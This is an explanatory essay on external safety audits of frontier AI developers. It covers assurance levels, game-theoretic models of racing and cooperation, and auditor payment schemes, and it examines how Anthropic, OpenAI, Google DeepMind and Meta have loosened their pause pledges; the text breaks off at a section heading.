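# External safety audits of frontier AI developers and their effect on incentives

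## What a safety audit of an AI developer is and whom it can influence

A safety audit of an AI developer is an outside party's check of the company's safety claims and practices against a standard, using information that is not public. Other industries have long had similar checks. Accounting firms read a company's private books and publish an opinion on them, and independent laboratories test consumer products. Proposals for AI audits concern frontier developers, the companies that build AI systems at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. It defines a frontier developer as a company that trains such systems from scratch or significantly extends what they can do, which excludes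 companies that only build products on someone else's model.

Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, is a former policy researcher at OpenAI. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues for outside audits (Fortune, 2026). Several of his co-authors work at organisations that already test models for developers. So the paper is a proposal by people who want audits, some of whom would probably conduct them. Its definitions are useful even to a reader who doubts the proposal.

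### Why public information is not enough

Frontier developers publish system cards, which describe a model's behaviour and test results, and safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards that each dangerous capability triggers. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue how much danger their models pose. Outsiders can check these documents for consistency, but mostly cannot check whether they are true.

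According to Brundage and colleagues, public material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether the result carries over to ordinary use, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding. Some models are never released to the public. A developer may use its strongest system only inside the company, and testing the public product reveals little about that system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, includes notes on how it covers unreleased models.

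Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A detailed account of how a model might help someone build a weapon could itself help that person, and details of training methods are useful to competitors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety work, could publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was because the material could speed up other developers. Asking companies to publish more would therefore be of limited help.

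*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for not relying on developers' own accounts. First, a developer might misrepresent what it knows, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years. Second, even an honest developer might not know what its models can do, because the range is vast and the company may have reasons not to look very hard.

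### Four depths of outside assessment

People in this field use "assess", "evaluate", "audit" and "verify" loosely, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) groups them under "third-party AI assessment". The differences matter for incentives because a developer can hide more from some kinds of assessor than from others. Assessments take roughly four forms, ranging from shallowest to deepest.

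A safety index is a published set of grades, based mostly on public information, that compares developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a current example.

An evaluation tests what one model can do or tends to do. It may be part of an audit, but it is narrower. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluated Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic mentions in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

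In a review of a risk report, outsiders read the developer's argument and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Such reviewers can catch weak inferences that testing alone would miss. However, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, points out that documents describe intended designs and may not match the system that is running.

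An audit of the whole organisation covers all the developer's models, its computing hardware, and how its people make decisions about safety. The closest current example is probably METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside four companies.

Auditing the whole organisation guards against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, where an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it. An auditor might confirm that the flagship product is well controlled while a riskier internal model runs elsewhere with wider permissions. A developer might guard its public service carefully but store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on poorly protected machines, and a thief could then run the model without safeguards. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat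 window may still do harm once other software chains many of its steps together. An auditor who examines only the model can also overestimate the risk, because strong controls around a worrying model may keep the actual risk low.

### The definition and the four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outside experts rigorously verifying a frontier developer's claims about its safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification means confirming that a specific statement is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used. Verification alone would be too easy to pass, because a company could claim only that it had thought about safety before a launch. Auditors therefore also measure the company against its own policies, applicable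 laws and the industry's best practices.

Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard existed for what a rigorous AI audit involves. The Frontier Model Forum and Brundage and colleagues also differ on who should direct an audit. The Forum describes outside assessment as a complement to internal work, with developers choosing the timing and depth likely to produce useful results. In Brundage and colleagues' account, auditors choose their own methods and can widen the inquiry in response to what they find.

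Because audits differ so much in depth, the same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level expresses how confident the auditor can be in a finding, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude at a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, its written reasoning, and a limited set of internal documents | Most of the company's statements, including that practice matches the documents |
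| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the workings of key systems, sample training logs, records of computing use and decisions, interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | That the monitoring works, the hardware is sound, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
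| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has a completely new method of evasion or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, a typical finding would be that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditors would notice a glaring gap between a policy and the supporting documents, but not a training run that nobody told them about.

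At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. This is enough to expose sloppiness or a company that reported only its favourable results, but probably not a careful fraud.

The two upper levels address deliberate deception. At AAL-3, auditors keep a running account of the company's computing power, which should reveal any large undisclosed training run, and someone other than the company must pay them. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for parties who assume the other side will cheat whenever it can. The paper's example is the United States and China checking each other's compliance with a basic safety agreement.

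Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. When they wrote, only AAL-1 had early pilots. They thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026 with some investment, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible in 2027 at the earliest. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

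Labelling an audit's assurance level matters because readers tend to assume too much. Financial auditing has a persistent "expectations gap" in which the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors have promised less than that. If customers mistook an AAL-1 finding for an AAL-3 one, the audit could do harm, because they would reward the developer for assurance that nobody had provided.

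### Why a finding expires

An AI system can become riskier without a change to the underlying model. The developer might connect it to a new tool, loosen a filter, or send some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that it expire when those change.

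Different parts of a company change at different speeds, so audits of them could follow different schedules. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release, a major training run or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and automated monitoring would run continuously on the live product. Existing assessments are already tied to particular dates. METR limited its pilot to the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and the Future of Life Institute issues its index twice a year. It remains unsettled how large a change should cancel a finding. If every small update did so, no finding would last, but if only very large changes did, a developer could pass an audit and then quietly drop the precautions that allowed it to pass.

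### The race to the bottom

The argument that competition erodes safety starts from the fact that several companies are trying to build the most capable AI. Safety work takes time and money, and a company that spends an extra three months on it may lose customers and investors to a rival that releases first. Each company might prefer that they all take the three months, but none can count on the others to do so, so each has a reason to cut safety work first. This race to the bottom requires no bad intentions, though formal models show that its strength depends on the conditions. Poor information makes it worse. Brundage and colleagues note that careless developers can make safety claims similar to those of careful ones at less expense, so buyers have little basis for rewarding care. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says that it publishes its index partly to counter this pressure, by making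 safety practices visible and putting companies' reputations at stake.

### Who could act on the result

Brundage and colleagues say that AI safety needs standards, incentives for companies to follow them, and evidence that they do. An audit mainly supplies the evidence. It changes a developer's incentives only if someone acts differently after learning the result and the developer expects them to. Audits have five main audiences.

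Customers could prefer a developer that has passed an audit, or refuse to buy from one that has not. Most businesses and public agencies lack the expertise to examine a frontier model themselves, so a shared assessment would save them work. They could also use it in court as evidence that they took reasonable care before using the system. This pressure would not affect every frontier developer, because some barely sell to businesses or do not yet sell anything.

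Investors could ask for an audit before funding a developer, or offer better terms after a good one. Insurers could charge an audited developer less, refuse to cover an unaudited one, or give better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Some insurers currently exclude AI-related harm altogether because they have too little data to price it. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is more plausible for the everyday risks of using AI systems than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing new ones.

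Audits can also influence a less obvious audience, the developer's own staff. Safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or approve a product early to meet a launch date, and an employee who objects would have a stronger case with an outside auditor's finding to support it. The paper proposes that the board and senior executives receive the full audit report, and that other employees could see a lightly redacted version. Employees who noticed that the report did not match the company's actual practices could tell the auditor or, with legal protection for whistleblowers, the government, and researchers with other job offers could leave.

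Governments have the strongest tools. They could require an audit before buying AI for hospitals or the military, or require audits of every developer above some threshold. They could also use the findings to enforce existing law through fines and lawsuits. Even without new powers, officials who understand the risks better can write better rules. This is a large part of why Anderljung and colleagues treat AI governance as an information problem.

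Rival developers could use audits in two ways. They could learn from them, since an auditor who works with several companies can pass on safeguards that worked elsewhere, as long as this reveals no trade secrets. They could also use audits to check what their competitors are doing in private, which they would need to know to coordinate a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause, but all three positions depend on other leading companies stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. An AAL-1 audit could not verify that a competitor had stopped, because the auditors would miss a hidden training run. An AAL-3 audit might, if the competitor agreed to one as well.

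## Why competing developers might cut safety work

Suppose that two developers are about to release similar products, and that each can be either careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 3, in whatever unit measures its long-run profit. A firm that is fast while its rival is careful earns 4 and leaves the rival with 1. If both are fast, each earns 2. One firm's earnings therefore look like this:

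| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 3 | 1 |
| Firm is fast | 4 | 2 |

A firm gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 by being fast if its rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival is fast. Each firm does better by being fast whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are only illustrative, but they make it possible to work out how much an audit would have to change these payoffs.

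### What an audit would have to add

Suppose a careful firm can buy an audit at a cost of *a*. Customers, insurers and investors who see a good result give the firm a safety premium *p*, in the form of extra sales, cheaper insurance or easier financing. The careful firm now earns 3 + *p* − *a* against a careful rival and 1 + *p* − *a* against a fast one. A fast firm still earns 4 against a careful rival and 2 against a fast one. Being careful is therefore more profitable when *p* − *a* > 1, which means the premium must exceed the cost of the audit plus the profit the firm gives up by going slower.

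If the law requires every firm to have the audit, fast firms pay *a* as well, so the audit cost no longer affects the comparison and careful firms do better when *p* > 1. With a premium of 1.2 and an audit cost of 0.5, the same audit works if it is compulsory but not if it is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues make the related point that wide participation can discourage companies from cutting corners for a short-term advantage.

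Penalties, like premiums, can give firms a reason to be careful. Suppose both firms have promised to be careful, and an auditor catches a broken promise with probability *q*, after which the firm loses *F*. Breaking the promise gains the firm 1 and loses it *qF* on average, so being careful is the better choice when *qF* > 1. The penalty must be above 2 if the auditor catches half of all breaches, and above 10 if it catches a tenth, which is far more than a fast firm earns. Even a perfect auditor has no effect on this choice if *F* is zero because nobody imposes a penalty, which matters when developers weaken their pledges to pause.

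The example leaves out the possibility of disaster and assumes that each firm knows whether it is ahead or behind. Formal models include both disasters and uncertainty about who is ahead, and their results do not all agree.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

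A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The maximum µ reflects how much skill matters. When µ is large, talent and resources mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

If a team knows nobody's capability, including its own, cutting its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of having a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), so safety falls as the number of teams *n* or their hostility *e* increases.

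If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams gamble and strong ones take more care. A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the two best teams matters. The leader wins, and its safety equals that gap divided by *e*, the highest level at which the runner-up still has no reason to undercut it. (In all these formulas safety stops at 1.) With µ set at 2, the chances of disaster come out as follows:

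| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

Greater hostility between teams never reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, except that a larger field can be safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors using a different model, in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed.

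In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, a result Armstrong and colleagues call the curse of too much information. Whether full knowledge is worse than partial knowledge depends on the model's other parameters. Full knowledge can be safer when hostility between teams is low and skill matters little.

An audit that revealed capabilities could therefore make a race worse. If an auditor published how strong each developer's unreleased models were, two developers might discover that they were about equally capable, and each would have a new reason to drop precautions. (When Anthropic redacted METR's evidence, it had a different worry, about helping rivals, but that also concerned capabilities.) The argument does not apply to findings about safeguards, because in this model the danger comes from knowing *c*, and an auditor can report on *s* without disclosing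 *c*.

Later work weakens the result even for capabilities. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied states racing for a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. On balance, they found public knowledge of capabilities less risky than private knowledge, except in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory. This exception covers Armstrong and colleagues' race, in which the highest score always wins.

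Their teams also choose only once, so nobody can react to what a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can continually adjust their speed. In this model, hiding internal capabilities makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Frontier developers release models often and watch each other closely, so this model seems to describe an ordinary year better. The older model fits better if a single breakthrough would decide the race.

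### The racer also bears the disaster

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, disputes that the race to develop AI is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, moving faster would be the better choice for each firm whatever its rivals did. But it may not be the better choice if moving faster might destroy everyone, including the firm.

In *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace starts from an ordinary arms race. Building weapons costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other, so both sides build. Grace then adds a probability *d* that, if either side builds, everything is destroyed and each side loses 10. A side that builds alone now expects 9 − 20*d*. At *d* = 0.5, Grace's example, a side whose rival holds back gets −1 by building and 0 by holding back. If the rival builds, it gets −6 by building and −10 by holding back. Each side therefore does best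 by matching the other. This is a stag hunt, a game with two stable outcomes, in which either both sides build or neither does.

With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *d* is below 45% and a stag hunt when it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither side should build, whatever the other does. The 45% threshold assumes that destruction is no worse than losing an arms race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post, calculates the threshold for other values. If destruction is nine times as bad as winning is good, the stag hunt begins at a 10% chance of disaster. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more.

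The difference matters a great deal for audits, as the two-firm game shows. Suppose that haste by either firm exposes both to an expected loss of *h*, and that the loss is no larger if both are hasty. If *h* is above 1, being fast against a careful rival yields less than 3, and the game becomes a stag hunt. A firm that believes its rival will be careful with probability *t* should then be careful whenever *t* × *h* > 1. If *h* is 1.5, the firm must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful. An audit that raised its confidence from one half to four fifths would change its decision without any premium or penalty. In the original game, the same audit would not change the decision, because even a firm certain of its rival's care would choose to be fast.

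There are good replies to Grace. Armstrong and colleagues had already modeled a race in which the racers bear the disaster, which gives every firm a payoff of 0, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) observes. The teams still cut safety, because somebody always builds the AI and no team can keep the world safe by staying out. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the market is large enough, firms race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broadly human-level abilities) even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if the winner gains a sizeable advantage, players race however large the shared catastrophe is. Grace's own payoffs suggest how this can happen. A side that expects its rival to build loses 10 by holding back, however likely destruction is.

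The people who decide may also face different payoffs from everyone else. Grace concedes in an essay for TIME that while most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, researchers and investors pursuing fame and fortune might care a lot.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh come closest to settling when each side is right. In their model, a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is the only stable pattern when this risk is low, racing and restraint are both possible when it is moderate, and only restraint is stable when it is high. Under restraint at high risk, the leader pauses at some distance above the threshold until safety or its rival catches up. The firms care only about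 profit, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they counted any of society's losses as their own.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, examines monitoring more closely, in a model where a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they eventually stop together. If detection is too slow, the firms can keep racing forever, which makes disaster certain. But when trust between the firms is moderate, faster detection can prevent both from stopping early, because it tempts each to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping early becomes possible again only when detection is faster still. An audit once or twice a year would be slow detection by this measure, so a small improvement on it might not help.

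### What makes cooperation likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the more general conditions under which a company will be careful if it thinks others will be. The three were working at OpenAI when they wrote it. They compare what a company expects from cooperating with what it expects from defecting, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. Five things favour cooperation:

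- High trust: each company thinks the other will probably cooperate.
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both are careful.
- Low exposure: a company loses little if it is careful and the other is not.
- Low advantage: a company gains little by exploiting a careful rival.
- Shared downside: both do badly if neither is careful.

An audit that only gives companies information about each other affects incentives by changing how much they trust each other. A safety premium increases what companies gain when they are all careful. It also reduces what a careful company loses when its rival rushes, because the careful company still collects the premium. A penalty reduces what a company gains by cheating. According to the paper, both trust and distrust can reinforce themselves, as one company's visible confidence in another encourages confidence in return.

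Repeated competition also gives companies a reason to cooperate on safety early on, because each can retaliate later if another cuts its safety work. This protection would be weaker if AI advanced so fast that one release decided which company led from then on.

The paper's examples from other industries suggest that information alone has limited effect. The US chemical industry had a voluntary programme called Responsible Care, and the nuclear industry has an institute that inspects power plants and shares good practice. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions, which correspond to *F* in the two-firm game.

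### Whether markets and courts already reward care

If safe products sell better and unsafe ones lead to lawsuits, developers have a financial incentive to make their products safe even without audits. Drug companies, like AI developers, gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures expensive enough to raise the "bottom" to a tolerable level of safety.

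*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) supports this optimism with a formal model in which a provider supplies a language model to several firms, and both provider and firms can spend money on safety. Competition among the firms leads them to spend more. When the provider spends more, the firms cut back somewhat, but total spending does not fall. The result is encouraging for companies that build on someone else's model. It applies less to frontier developers, because only the provider's customers compete in the model, and the provider is not racing another provider to a breakthrough.

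Askell and colleagues give several reasons to expect weaker incentives for safety in AI than in medicine. Buyers, and sometimes the developers themselves, know too little about how safe a model is. Much of the harm would also fall on people who never bought the product, and so cannot punish the company by taking their business elsewhere.

Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a developer worth $100 billion releases a product with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. A purely self-interested company would base its spending on precautions on the smaller figure.

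The objection is therefore strongest for frequent, visible failures, where customers learn from experience and courts can award damages. With rare catastrophes, customers would learn of the danger only after the harm was done. An audit could inform them beforehand, but it would not by itself make the company answerable for the other $99 billion.

### When cheaper safety raises the risk

When auditors pass good safeguards from one developer to another, all of them need fewer resources to reach a given level of safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that this can increase risk.

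In one model, two states can each wait, use a weaker, well-understood version of a technology, or use the strongest version they can build. Making the strongest version safer lowers the danger of each use, but it also tempts a state that had been holding back to use it. In one example with fairly low hostility, the state that is behind holds back when the strongest version carries a risk slightly above 17%. Once the risk drops just below 17%, both states use the strongest version at every stage, and the total risk of disaster goes up.

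The effect disappears once a technology is so safe that everyone already uses its strongest version, because nobody can then be tempted to switch to a stronger one. It is also weaker between bitter rivals, who tend to take the risk anyway. Other models favour sharing. Grace describes a case in which a rival puts all its effort into speed, but half of any safety work a developer does also protects the rival. The developer's best selfish choice is then to put all its effort into safety. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, although it never rules out racing.

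Auditors should look at what a developer does after its safeguards improve, because a company that responds by releasing a much more dangerous model may have offset the reduction in risk.

### Paying auditors to keep looking

The condition *qF* > 1 treats the detection rate *q* as fixed, but an auditor has to spend money to keep it high. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked in *Both eyes open* what kind of payment would make that spending worthwhile. They consider private regulators whom the government licenses and pays. Unlike ordinary auditors, these regulators can force a company to slow down when they catch it being unsafe.

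In the paper's main example, a regulator can spend 1 unit of money on good tools and staff and catch 60% of unsafe companies, or spend nothing and catch none. Companies see which it has chosen before they decide how to behave. The obvious scheme, a bounty paid only for catching an unsafe company, fails because a regulator that invests deters companies from being unsafe. It then has nobody to catch and loses the money it spent, so it would do better to spend nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies go back to cutting corners.

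The paper's "vigilant incentive" reverses this arrangement. The government pays every regulator 1.2 for each company and takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. A regulator that invests and deters its companies from unsafe behaviour ends with 0.2, while one that doesn't invest loses its fee and ends with 0.

Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that copy whoever is doing well. Where companies preferred to be unsafe but society preferred them to be safe, almost no regulators invested under the bounty, while many, but not all, did under vigilant payments. After a long period of good behaviour, some regulators became complacent and unsafe companies returned.

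In Bova and colleagues' main case, a detection rate of about 60% brought companies' behaviour in line with what society would want. At higher rates, companies also avoided risks that were worth taking because the danger was small and the gain from speed was large. Whether such risks are worth taking depends on who would suffer from a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the earlier model on which the paper builds, only the unsafe company bears the risk. If a disaster would also hurt millions of outsiders, some of the apparent over-regulation would be justified, and Bova and colleagues accept that large harms to others call for more generous incentives.

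The scheme's weak point is that government officials need some ability to inspect frontier companies themselves. Without it, they can't find out that a regulator missed something and take back its fee. A lazy regulator then keeps its fee and the scheme becomes a flat payment, which Bova and colleagues show would have no effect on how hard regulators look.

### Which assumptions decide the matter

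Much of the disagreement is about how much a developer gains by being first. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage but admit that this may be wrong. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in many markets they do better. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can even make firms too slow, as each waits for its rivals to discover the dangers. In their model, a race to the bottom requires a first-mover advantage and becomes more likely as the firms' technologies grow more alike. If speed gained a firm only 0.3 in the two-firm game instead of 1, a premium of just over 0.3 after audit costs would outweigh that gain, but no plausible premium would be enough if one release could win the whole market.

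The effect of an audit also depends on why a developer is rushing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into discounting of the future, harm that falls on others, and competition with rivals. An audit that reassures a developer about its competitors addresses only the competition. A developer that is impatient or ignores harm to outsiders would still rush, however careful its competitors were.

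The models assume that firms calculate their interests correctly, but people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants played a race, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. Under the rules described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the unsafe choice always earns more in that round, for example 2.4 against 1.0 when the opponent plays safe, but it brings a growing risk later that strikes only the company in the lead. Participants often chose the unsafe option even when that risk could reach 90%. Those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead, and pairs who had both been unsafe tended to continue. Unlike executives, the participants had no safety teams or lawyers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often real companies cut corners. It does suggest that a large risk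 to the company itself may not be enough to stop it from doing so.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in the racer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace compares developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do. The fact that the cities are racing does not show that winning would be good for them. If developers are in a similar position, an audit that convinced them their own models were dangerous could slow them down without a premium or a fine. If they are right that racing serves their interests, the audit would have to change how much they gain from moving fast.

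## The pause pledges that developers weakened

Pause pledges offer evidence of how real developers behave, which formal models cannot settle. A pause pledge is a developer's promise to stop training or releasing a model if safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each voluntarily published one in some form since 2023, and a company that broke its promise risked little besides embarrassment. In the two-firm game this is a penalty *F* close to zero, so the race argument predicts that a company will soften its pledge once it might lose ground to a rival by keeping it.

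Anthropic did roughly that in 2026. The other companies fit the prediction less well, and OpenAI has since paused some training and cancelled a release, which a simple version of the argument would not predict.

### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company scaled its models faster than it could follow its own safety procedures. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

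Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, has two lists instead. One contains the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do. The other contains measures it thinks the whole industry should take, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between the lists is widest for AI that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Under the industry list, developers should have a strong argument that using or stealing the model would not make anyone, including teams backed by the most powerful states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own list for such AI includes ambitious security research, central logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and externally reviewed risk reports. The company could do everything on its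 own list and still have a model that fails the industry standard. Under its old policy, Anthropic had to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It now commits to describing the shortfall in a risk report. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers are creating anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

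Anthropic describes its reason for the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is the careful firm's payoff of 1 in the two-firm game, though Anthropic presents it as a loss to the public as well as to the firm. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor, and Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to pause, and it concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

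The old promise was also less absolute than it sounded, because earlier versions of the policy let the company loosen key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. Some outsiders, however, recall employees describing the policy as binding. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow the company closely think it broke its word. The panel behind the AI Safety Index has also criticised the retreat.

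### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. Under it, the company could continue developing a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "high" or lower, rather than "critical", the top rating.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in its version of 15 April 2025, still contains a pledge to pause. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of these areas, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The new version also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI argues that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. Fortune (2025) reported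 criticism of this clause at the time.

Under Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment or respond in another way, such as by running more precise tests. In the February 2025 version, the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, because the measures would protect society only if all the relevant developers took them.

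Meta hardly retreated, because its pledge depended on other developers from the beginning. In its first Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" meant that the promise would not apply if a rival's model already offered the same help.

### How the competitor clauses work

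The clauses differ in what a company must know about its rivals and what it does when it doesn't know. Anthropic's clauses are in an appendix with three scenarios, which is still part of version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 8 July 2026. In the table, "highly capable" refers to the threshold of compressing two years of progress into one.

| Clause | Evidence the company needs | What it then does | Without that evidence |
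|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic's rivals are careful | Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delays until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk | No promise to delay |
| A rival has a better safeguard | Anthropic could adopt it for similar or less effort | Tries hard to match it, but need not delay | No promise to match it |
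| OpenAI's rival is careless | The rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | Keeps its safeguards |

Anthropic's second clause resembles the cooperative strategy in a stag hunt. But Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. Audits could supply some of that information, but every relevant competitor would need one, and the promise would have no effect if even one developer refused to let auditors in.

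Under OpenAI's clause, the safeguards stay in place while OpenAI doesn't know that a rival is careless, so an audit that exposed one could give OpenAI grounds to relax. OpenAI says it would first confirm the facts rigorously, and would then announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove it. Staying more protective than a careless rival is a weak constraint. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempted misuse and the rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could drop to 50% and still meet that condition. OpenAI also says the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This condition is much stricter, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

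### The 2023 White House commitments

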